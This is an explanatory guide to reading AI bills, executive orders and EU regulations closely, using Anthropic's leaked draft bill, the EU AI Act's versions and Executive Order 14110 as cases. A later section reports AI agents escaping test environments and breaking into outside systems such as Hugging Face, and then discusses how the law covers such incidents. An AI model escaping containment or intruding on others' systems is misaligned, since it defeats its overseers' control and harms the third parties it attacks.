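# Reading the text of AI bills, executive orders and regulations

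## Why the text comes first, and how to read it

Most people learn what an AI law or government order contains from news reports, press releases, company statements and forum posts. Many people who work on AI policy think that these are a poor basis for judging a measure, and that anyone who wants to praise or attack a bill, executive order or regulation should read the text first. Lawyers do this as a matter of course, but much of the argument over AI measures is among engineers, researchers and campaigners without legal training, and the drafts they argue about can change from month to month.

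One example is a draft federal AI safety law that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had been circulating among a few congressional offices. The news outlet Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) began by reporting that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

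Critics who read the draft itself found problems in its wording on state laws. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would preempt (override with federal law) state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Much of that resembled the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed to wording that the Act lacks, which would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law.

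Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that preemption should be narrow, and that the new wording would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. The fault was that one clause reached too far, which nobody could have learned from the billion-dollar threshold in the headlines.

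The same draft illustrates the usual reasons for reading the text first. Summaries drop conditions. "The government could block a model" is a fair headline, but under the draft the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft does not also require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.

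Definitions decide scope, and a summary seldom has room for them. Stanciuc reported that the draft's thresholds mirror California's AI laws, which is right for the thresholds of harm but not for the compute threshold. Rijo (2026) found in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A reader who assumed that every threshold matched California's would wrongly think the bill excludes models between those two figures.

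Writers also copy each other's errors. On October 23 the consultant Mark Neely (2026), citing a news article, wrote in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the full draft was still unpublished. Hashim had linked to the whole draft four days earlier. Neely may have meant that Anthropic had not officially released it, but his readers would have thought there was no text to read. He rightly advised that the drafting matters most in the definitions, the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and the question of who may apply to the court, all of which he could have looked up in the draft.

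Reading the text corrects misreadings but doesn't settle disagreements, and people often confuse the two. A misreading is a false statement of what a clause provides, and anyone with the document can correct it. A disagreement is about what the clause would do in practice. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mowshowitz both read the clause on blocking models correctly but disagree about its effects. In a long post of December 2026, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei argued that a blanket power to block models sounds stricter than a duty to go through the courts but may prove laxer, since an agency that never has to justify its decisions can grow careless about what it approves. Mowshowitz holds the opposite view, that when risks are irreversible the government must be able to take a model down first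 and argue afterwards.

### Kinds of document, kinds of clause

A bill is a proposal before a legislature and has no legal force. Legislators amend it, sometimes heavily, and each amended version replaces the one before, so a description that was accurate in spring can be wrong by August. A bill becomes a statute once the legislature passes it and, usually, a president or governor signs it. Anthropic's text was a discussion draft without a sponsor, which is a stage earlier than a bill.

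An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal agencies. It takes its force from the constitution or existing statutes, and a later president can cancel it. Congress often gives an agency delegated authority, meaning power to fill in or change details later. The agency uses that power by issuing rules, normally after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. A valid rule can bind a company just as a statute can. In the European Union, a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, without a national law to bring it in. Governments often issue a fact sheet alongside any of these, but it has no legal force, even when the same office wrote both documents.

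Only some sentences in the document are operative, meaning that they create a duty, power, right or penalty, usually with the word "shall", "must" or "may". A purpose clause, such as the "findings" of an American bill, explains why the measure exists and by itself requires nothing. (The "Findings" section of the leaked draft was empty, which did not affect any duty in the bill.) EU laws open instead with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles and guide their interpretation but create no duty on their own. A definition clause fixes what a term means in that document, even if it means something different elsewhere. A definition that begins with "means" normally sets the limits of the term, while one that begins with "includes" normally leaves room for things it doesn't list.

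### A reading order

Few people need to read a long bill from start to finish. The order below begins with the questions whose answers change how you read the rest.

1. Status and version. Establish what the document is, who issued it and when somebody last edited it. Rijo did this well with the leaked draft, recording 37 pages, a header marking it as privileged, a last edit on September 29, three alternative titles in brackets, and no bill number, committee or mention of Anthropic. He therefore treated the authorship as unverified. This step catches anger at a clause that the drafters have already removed, and also the habit of treating a sketch as a finished proposal.

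2. Definitions. Read them before the duties, and follow each term into the terms beneath it. In the leaked draft a "frontier developer" is anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model"; a frontier model is in turn a kind of "foundation model"; and the operations that count towards 10^25 include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. So a company could cross the line by modifying a model that began below it. This step catches mistakes about who is covered.

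3. Duties. Find each "shall" and "must" and write down who has to do what, and by when. The largest developers would publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within days. Outside evaluators would grade the models every 180 days and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Aspirations that commentators have promoted to requirements tend to fall away here.

4. Exemptions. Look for "except", "unless" and "notwithstanding", which may stand many pages from the duty they cut back. The draft's preemption clause reads very differently once the reader reaches the carve-outs for state laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

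5. Enforcement and penalties. Ask who may act, before which body, on what showing, and with what result. Under the draft only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, in a single federal court in Washington, for an initial 45 days. Several penalty amounts were still blank, so nobody could yet say what a breach would cost. A duty that looks severe may turn out to have nothing behind it, and the reverse happens too.

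6. Dates. A statute can exist for months before it requires anything. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Other laws phase in their duties over years.

7. Delegated authority. See what an agency may change without going back to the legislature. Hashim's sharpest complaint about the draft concerned an absence: the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws displaced as well, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. A reader who looks only at what is on the page will miss this sort of thing.

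8. Background law. Existing statutes and court decisions fix what many of the words mean and what happens where the text is silent. Calvin's claim that the draft would make court orders harder to get than they are now is a comparison, and half of it lies outside the bill. This step comes last because it is the hardest for a layman, and because the earlier ones show which legal questions need an answer.

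### A dispute over one clause

Delegated authority was the main issue in an argument over an earlier text. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the "Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024", a complete model bill for any member of Congress willing to introduce it. It would have created a new federal agency, sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern, and required separate permits for the hardware, training, model weights and deployment of high-concern systems.

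On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a critic objected that the bill was not future-proof. One of the people behind the bill replied that Section 6, unusually, let the agency modify all the technical definitions in the statute by regulation. The critic still thought that neither the definitions nor the methods of governance would last. Another participant asked why one bill had to foresee the whole future when Congress could always legislate again. The critic answered that good statutes use broad terms and leave the technical specifics to the executive, whereas this one specified figures such as 10^26 operations, and nobody knows that danger begins there. In time every model might exceed that figure, including harmless ones, or better algorithms might let dangerous models stay below it, so the bill would first cover models it was never meant to cover and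 later perhaps cover none.

The defender answered by quoting the opening of the rulemaking section, which gives the agency's head power "to update or modify any of the technical thresholds in Section 3(s)". The purpose is to keep the definitions protecting against major security risks despite, among other things, "improvements in algorithmic efficiency".

The defender is right on the narrow point. The critic faulted the bill for lacking a power that it contains, and the clause even mentions the critic's own example. Quoting the bill was the right reply to that misreading.

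However, the quotation covers only the thresholds in Section 3(s), which is narrower than the defender's paraphrase, "all the technical definitions in the statute". In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading, the tiers of concern are in Section 3(u). They are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The lettering may have changed between versions, or the drafters may have made a mistake. Mowshowitz puts the line between low and medium concern at 10^24 operations, so the critic's 10^26 could belong to a higher tier or to another version of the bill. If the letters are right, a developer's lawyer would start with this mismatch, and an agency that wanted to change the tiers would have to rely on other wording: its general power to make rules to carry out the act, the fact that the 10^24 line applies only "initially", or a yearly review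 of the high-concern thresholds under Section 8(c).

The power to update thresholds also does not settle whether they will be tightened or relaxed. The yearly review requires the agency to correct thresholds that have become inadequate. Mowshowitz thought the test should be whether they are "adequate and necessary", so that the agency would also have to relax a limit that no longer made sense. The rulemaking clause seems to allow the agency to relax thresholds but does not require it to, so the critic's fear of catching harmless models is only partly answered. The complaint about methods of governance also remains, because adjusting the thresholds leaves the permit system in place. Whether permits will still suit AI in ten years is a disagreement about effects, which no clause can resolve.

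The defender, who drafts bills for a living, had also misremembered a bill. In the post that began the discussion, the defender cited the Nucleic Acid Synthesis Act for a requirement that came from Section 4.4(b)(iii) of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. When a commenter pointed this out, the defender promised a correction.

### Shortcuts and working habits

A reader of the Center for AI Policy's own announcement could not have judged the dispute, because the six key provisions it listed, from the new agency to whistleblower protection, did not include the power to rewrite thresholds.

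Mowshowitz nearly missed it too. He took the rulemaking sections for boilerplate and at first skipped them, relying on a summary by Gemini, Google's AI model. It described significant flexibility, including power to update technical definitions, balanced by congressional review. The gist was right, but the summary, as he quotes it, omits the cross-reference to Section 3(s), which may determine how far the power extends. Gemini did worse with a clause requiring a new training permit whenever a developer adds "features" not included in the original permit. It guessed that a new button for clearing the chat history might count, while an improvement in the model's speed or efficiency would not. Mowshowitz put much of the blame on the drafting, but also observed that Gemini had trouble keeping the issues straight. One person's experience with a model from early 2024 doesn't establish an error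 rate, and today's models are far stronger, but it suggests using such summaries to find which clauses to read in full.

Other parts of his method are also worth copying. He puts the section number beside each comment so anyone can check it, and he keeps what a provision requires apart from what he thinks of it. He also states which parts he skipped and asks readers to tell him what he missed, which most commentators don't do. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", and Mowshowitz admitted he could not tell from the text whether that was so. He wanted a lawyer who would distinguish clearly unconstitutional bills from merely doubtful ones, preferably with probabilities, but could not find one.

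Amodei's post, as 凤凰网 translates it, describes spending many hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047, the AI safety bill California was considering in 2024. Amodei reread the bill, asked companies about their objections, studied how legislation had worked in other industries and read informed sceptics, then wrote much of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. In the same post, Amodei admits to never having read the 2026 draft and accepts that its preemption language was too broad.

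## Finding the right version: the EU AI Act and its drafts

The EU's AI Act went through several complete versions before it became law, and the EU has amended it since. A reader needs to know which version a statement about the Act is based on before trusting it.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its AI proposal in April 2021. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, agreed its own version in December 2022, and the directly elected Parliament adopted another in June 2023. Negotiators from the three institutions then met in closed sessions called trilogues and announced a political deal on 9 December 2023. Lawyers tidied and renumbered the result, and Parliament and the Council voted on it. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, published the only legally binding version on 12 July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

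Each stage can make the previous text obsolete. When Parliament voted on changes to the Act in June 2026, it noted in a footnote to *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) that its new position "replaces the amendments adopted on 26 March 2026".

### The Technomancers article

On 13 May 2023, two days after two committees of Parliament voted for a long list of amendments, the website Technomancers.ai published *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023). According to the article, the amended Act would ban American companies such as OpenAI and Google from offering API access to generative models, which lets other firms' software use them. If unlicensed models became available in Europe, it would also penalise open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to use and modify, and GitHub, where many of them publish. Fines would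 reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

The article was right about the open-source exemption. Article 2(5e) of Parliament's text exempted AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider marketed them as part of a high-risk system or of certain other regulated systems. But it ended with the words "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models", which were large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Article 28b then imposed duties on their providers, whether or not the licence was open. The article also correctly quoted the draft's test for foreign companies, which was whether a system's output "is intended to be used in the Union". (The adopted Article 2(1)(c) drops "intended", so that quotation is now out of date.)

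It was wrong about what those providers would have to do. Article 28b required them to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, test the model, document it and register it in an EU database before release. That is a great deal of work for a small team, but it is not a licence, because no authority had to approve the model. Outside certification and the duties of importers belonged to the rules for certain high-risk systems. The definition clause also limited "importer" to someone established in the EU who markets a foreign company's system there, which does not obviously describe GitHub. The fine was wrong too. Parliament's text set fines of €20 million or 4% for failures of data governance and transparency in high-risk systems, and €10 million or 2% for breaches of the foundation-model duties. Article 28b did cover API access, because it included models offered "as a service",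 but on the same conditions as any other release.

The exclusion in Article 2(5e) depended on "foundation model", a term the draft defined. A commenter on a forum that reposted *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* objected that "generative" was too vague to mean anything in law, but that objection was to the article's wording.

A rebuttal in Analytics India Magazine made the opposite error. It claimed that the draft did not target open source at all, citing an estimate that such software could add €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP, and it left out the sentence about foundation models when describing the exemption. GitHub evidently thought the problem was real. In July 2023 it joined Creative Commons and others in a letter asking lawmakers to support open-source development and clarify what counts as an AI component, according to Akin Gump's *Technology Organizations Address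 Open-Source Development in EU AI Act* (2023).

The adopted Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models", and Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The claim that "open-source foundation models get no exemption" was therefore accurate in June 2023 but wrong a year later.

### Six weeks without a text

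Between the political deal and 22 January 2024, the public had no access to the agreed text. Commentators relied on press releases, what negotiators told reporters, and three older versions that the deal had superseded.

On that Monday in January, Luca Bertuzzi, then technology editor of the news site Euractiv, posted what he called "the final text". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it as an 892-page table with four columns: the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and, on the right, the draft agreement with changes marked. Soon afterwards Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in Parliament, shared a 258-page consolidated version. Governments had received the text only the day before. Bertuzzi reported that national officials had no time to analyse all of it and would have to concentrate on the key articles.

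The long table is the right document for tracing where a phrase came from. Each row shows whose wording survived and what the negotiators rejected. But only the fourth column records the deal, and a word search will often land in one of the other three, so it is easy to quote a clause that was dropped.

The shorter document is better for finding out what the law would require. Its first 82 pages are recitals, as the law firm Lewis Silkin pointed out, so a reader looking for duties could start almost a third of the way in. Lewis Silkin also warned that the leak might not be final, although people were calling it that, and that technical changes could follow. The numbering did change. For example, a passage on providers who should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" was Recital 60(q) in the leak and is Recital 114 in the Act.

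### Following the dates

The Council's announcement of the December deal gave a general transition period of two years, with exceptions. When the text leaked, Joe Jones of IAPP noticed that the obligations for high-risk systems would start only after 36 months, a change the public seemed to have missed. Lewis Silkin also reported three years instead of the expected two.

The adopted Act was more specific. It set a three-year deadline for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, but a two-year deadline for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Either the drafters narrowed the clause after January or early readers missed a condition in it. The dates changed again in 2026.

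| Version | High-risk uses in Annex III | High-risk AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, December 2023 | Two years, with exceptions | Two years, with exceptions |
| Leak, January 2024, as IAPP summarised it | 36 months | 36 months |
| Official Journal, July 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| After amendment, July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The adopted Act starts the duties of general-purpose model providers on 2 August 2025, consistent with IAPP's summary of the leak, which put them a year after entry into force. However, Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* also notes the later date. Someone who read only the main list of dates in Article 113 would date the duties two years too early for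 an older model.

Readers can check for later changes on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law. Its entry for the Act gives the July 2024 publication and lists the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). An amending law is tedious to read because it consists mostly of instructions to replace or insert paragraphs. EUR-Lex also produces consolidated versions that incorporate the changes, which are convenient but have no legal force.

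The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Besides postponing them, it:

- bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 and subject to conditions on the provider's purpose and safeguards;
- gives generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial;
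- softens Article 4, so that companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level;
- narrows the definition of "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk;
- gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, detailed powers to inspect and fine the providers of certain AI systems.

The amendment does not change Article 111(3), so the deadline for older models stands. It also does not change the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8). Recital 1 could mislead a hurried reader because it gives the old timetable, in which all of the Act's rules apply by 2 August 2027. The operative part moves the last date to August 2028.

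### How much a recital can do

Recitals can still be worth reading. In April 2025 Katalina Hernandez pointed out on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the Act contains the phrase "alignment with human intent". Alignment is the researchers' term for getting AI systems to do what people want. The phrase is in Recital 110, so someone who reads only the articles will miss it. It appears in a list of risks that international approaches have identified, alongside chemical and biological risks and models that copy themselves or train other models.

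Recital 110 is not binding, though. The duty is in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act's broad definition of "systemic risk" covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and does not mention alignment. The recital helps to show that legislators had in mind harms such as a model escaping its developer's control. The Commission reads the duty that way, and told Joana Soares of Tech Policy Press that the risks include potential loss of control (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

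The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a provision must be read in light of its wording, its context and the purpose of the rules it belongs to. Recitals are part of the context and often the best evidence of purpose. In case C-215/88 the Court accepted that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but held that it cannot itself be one. In case C-162/97 it added that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the actual provisions.

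Recital 109 of the Act conflicts with Article 2(6). The article exempts models "specifically developed and put into service" for the sole purpose of scientific research. The recital refers to people who "develop or use" models for such research, which would also exempt a commercial model that somebody merely uses in a laboratory. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) concludes that this wider reading seems to conflict with EU law, because the recital would override the article.

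Where the article is merely unclear, a recital has more influence. The amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design is significantly changed, but it leaves unclear whether "systems" means each unit sold or the whole product line. Under Recital 39 of the amending law, it means the product line, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling identical ones. A court could follow that reading without contradicting the article, so manufacturers have good reason to know about it.

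### The agents that escaped

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke out of test environments at several companies. One of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers such cases. The answer depends largely on provisions that the July amendments did not change.

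The companies' best argument is Article 2(8). It excludes from the Act any research, testing or development activity on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. He said experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model.

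The Commission answers that the duty to manage a model's systemic risk runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The law firm Freshfields traces this lifecycle duty to Recitals 114 and 115, and PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes the Commission's 2025 guidelines to the same effect. Recitals and guidelines cannot override an exclusion in an article. Article 55 itself gives the Commission stronger support, because it covers risks stemming from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model.

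The two positions are partly compatible. Once a company markets a model, its duties can reasonably cover how it trained and tested that model beforehand. The difficult case is a model that never leaves the company. Pistillo argues that a company which uses such a model for its own work has put a system "into service", and that Recital 97 then treats the model inside it as placed on the market. Testing before that point would remain exempt. This reading has two weaknesses. The definition of putting into service requires use "in the Union", while much of this work happens in California. Recital 97 also exempts some purely internal uses.

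Calling the work "research" does not settle the matter either. Pistillo notes that Article 2(6) requires science to be the sole purpose, and that Recital 25 distinguishes it from product-oriented research. He takes a definition of "scientific research" from the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits the term to small-scale work under controlled conditions. A test that an agent can break out of would not fit that definition well. But a recital in the EU's data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, to include privately funded work and technological development.

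Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. An accidental escape that leads to the hacking of a real company hardly fits that definition, though the phrase alone seems to cover it. However, the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights favours a narrow exclusion, and EU courts usually read exceptions narrowly. No court has yet ruled on the question.

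The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the Commission had confirmed OpenAI filed no formal report on another escape, which involved the software repository RubyGems. The article presented this as a failure to comply, but acknowledged that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

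News reports have also described the procedure as further along than it was. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had asked them for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In December, a spokesperson said those requests were the only step so far, and the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

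Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, it may have to show a failure that continued into August 2026 to impose a fine. The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. The RubyGems escape happened before that, in May, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July.

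## Telling what an order does from what is said about it: Executive Order 14110

Executive orders are easier to track down than EU laws because the US government publishes one official version of each in its gazette, the Federal Register. Readers who make a mistake usually misjudge what an order can do. It cannot impose new duties on companies unless it uses a power that Congress has already granted.

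President Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October 2023. The official text is the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Mowshowitz read all of it, a little under 20,000 words, and concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly requires reports, almost all of them from within the government.

### Sorting the verbs

Looking for "shall" does not get a reader far here, since nearly every clause has one. The verb that follows it matters more.

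| Verb | Example | What it means for people outside government |
|---|---|---|
| Require | Section 4.2(a): Commerce shall require developers of certain large models to give it information | They must report once Commerce acts |
| Report | Section 4.3(a)(ii): the Treasury shall publish a report on how financial firms can manage AI-related cyber risks | No duty |
| Propose | Section 4.2(c): Commerce shall propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | No duty until Commerce adopts a final rule |
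| Consider | Section 5.1(b): the State Department shall consider letting some visa holders renew inside the country | No duty, and the department may decide against it |

Even section 4.2(a) puts its duty on the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to impose the reporting requirement. It can reach companies because it invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The cloud clauses rely on a different statute, which covers economic emergencies. If an order seems to bind private companies but has no statute behind it, the duty probably falls only on officials.

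The order also reaches people outside government through federal funding. Section 4.4(b)(iii), which the bill drafter on the EA Forum had credited to the wrong document, directs agencies that fund life-science research to make it a condition of funding that grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a screening framework. The condition does not apply to laboratories that take no federal money.

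The definitions weaken some clauses further. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, so the order only encourages them to act. Even Mowshowitz, a careful reader, told sellers of cloud computing that they "need to report" foreign customers, but the order only required Commerce to propose a rule requiring this.

### The fact sheet and the text

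The White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is misleading about safety tests. It says that developers of risky models would have to share the results of "all red-team safety tests", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and that these measures would ensure AI systems are safe "before companies make them public".

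Section 4.2 is narrower. It requires companies to report results from tests based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had yet to write. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any testing they had conducted on a list of dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and models that copy themselves. The section does not expressly require companies to run tests. It also does not make them wait for approval or let officials stop a release. Mowshowitz summed up the rule as letting companies do whatever they want as long as they tell the government what they did and did not do.

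Reporters and lawyers claimed more for the order than the fact sheet did. Zahn (2023) wrote in *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI. Here's what they are*, published by ABC News on the evening of the signing, that companies must conduct safety tests and that the government could make them improve or abandon a product if the results were worrying. According to a legal alert on JD Supra, the government would enforce requirements on models before anyone could use them. Section 4.2 gives the government neither power. Zahn quoted the fact sheet's sentence about safety before release, which may be where the idea came from.

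The fact sheet accurately promised "guidance" on watermarking, meaning hidden marks that identify AI output, but it was easy to read more into this. Mowshowitz at first credited the order with requiring all AI content to be identifiable. He corrected this after reading the order, which didn't require any company to watermark anything. Section 4.5 gave Commerce 240 days to report on existing techniques and another 180 days to write guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own content. If each step took the full time allowed, the last would have been due in June 2025, five months after the order was revoked.

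The fact sheet leaves out the compute thresholds, although Mowshowitz considered the reporting duties they trigger the most important part of the order. Without the thresholds, a developer could not tell whether its model "poses a serious risk".

### The arithmetic of section 4.2

Section 4.2(b) tells Commerce to define which models and computing clusters are covered and to keep the definition up to date. Until it does, the reporting duties apply to:

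- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and fast enough links between its machines (over 100 gigabits per second).

(The gazette's plain-text edition prints the exponents between backslashes, so a careless copy turns 10^26 into 1026.)

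A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold, running at full speed, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model that reaches the general threshold. It would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their theoretical maximum.

One reader, whose post Mowshowitz included in a roundup of reactions, misread the reporting threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations or 10^23 integer operations. Floating-point arithmetic handles numbers with a decimal point, and integer arithmetic handles whole numbers. But the order uses the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" for every threshold, and the lower figure of 10^23 applies to models trained on biological data. On the reader's interpretation, a chatbot trained with integer arithmetic would have to be reported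 at a thousandth of the real threshold, while a protein model trained in the ordinary way would not have to be reported until it reached 10^26. Mowshowitz made a similar but smaller mistake when he gave the cluster threshold as 10^20 "integer operations".

A start-up founder in the roundup converted the thresholds into H100s, the Nvidia chips that AI companies most wanted at the time. The founder put the training threshold at 414 million H100 hours. That is right only if the chip does about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second, its speed in 32-bit arithmetic. Developers mostly train large models in 16-bit or shorter formats, and at 16 bits an H100 manages about 10^15 per second. So:

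10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 seconds, and 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 28 million hours.

The founder's figure was therefore about fifteen times too high. It was also inconsistent with the same post's claim that 50,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic would make a reportable cluster. For that to be true, each chip would have to perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second, a speed Nvidia advertises for calculations that can skip half the numbers. At 10^15 operations per second, a reportable cluster would need 100,000 chips. The founder was arguing that the rules would soon catch ordinary computers, so overstating the hours weakened the argument.

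The order's wording causes some of the confusion about clusters, because a cluster's "theoretical maximum" depends on the number format and section 4.2 doesn't specify one. The training threshold doesn't have this problem because it is based on the number of operations a developer used, regardless of how fast the chips were.

The order also leaves unclear whether developers of small biology models must report. It requires reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as having at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but Section 4.2(b) applies the interim thresholds to "any model". Many biology models are far smaller than the definition requires. The threshold specific to biology would do little if it excluded them, but a developer's lawyer could have argued that it did.

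### Do reporting duties grow?

Critics objected mainly to what the order would lead to. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it let agencies gradually turn voluntary guidelines into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime", and that Congress's inaction made this easier. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, pointed out that computers keep getting more powerful, so a fixed computing threshold would in time catch small companies without compliance departments. He added that governments tend to ask for more in their reports over time. Ng wanted to regulate uses of AI, such as medical products, not the underlying technology. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok mocked the idea that a law calling for reports can't be burdensome, since such laws have grown into huge drains on time before.

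Mowshowitz agreed that regulation often grows this way and does great harm. But he thought that the argument, taken to its conclusion, would forbid the government from ever asking for a report, and that the critics offered no alternative except doing nothing. He argued that a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also pay to describe its safety measures. He also thought that better algorithms might one day call for a lower threshold, not a higher one. He thought regulating only uses would be more intrusive, because somebody would have to watch what everyone does with a model, whereas very large training runs are few.

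The order's text partly supports each side. The threshold Ng discussed was not fixed, since Commerce had to update it "as needed on a regular basis", but the order did not require Commerce to raise it. Commerce could use this power to change which models and clusters companies had to report, but not to add a licence requirement or a safety standard.

Thierer's case is stronger than Mowshowitz allows in his reply. Section 4.3(a)(iv) directs officials to take steps to "mandate" AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, "through regulatory or other appropriate action". Those guidelines were to draw on NIST's voluntary risk management framework. The order therefore calls for turning voluntary guidance into requirements, as Thierer described, but only for critical infrastructure. Section 4.4(a) also calls for recommendations on regulating the training and release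 of models that could help make weapons.

The order's text cannot show how far the agencies would have gone. The order lasted less than fifteen months, which was too short to test the prediction properly. A new president ended it, and that tells us little about what agencies do when left alone.

### Tracing the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). Section 2 revokes 78 earlier orders and memoranda, and lists Biden's AI order as item (ggg). The title of Order 14148 does not mention AI, which may explain why so many people credit a different document with the revocation.

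Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, says in its purpose clause that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but none of its operative clauses revokes Order 14110. Section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110" and tells officials to review what agencies did under it. Where those actions conflict with the new policy, agencies must suspend, revise or rescind them, or propose to, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

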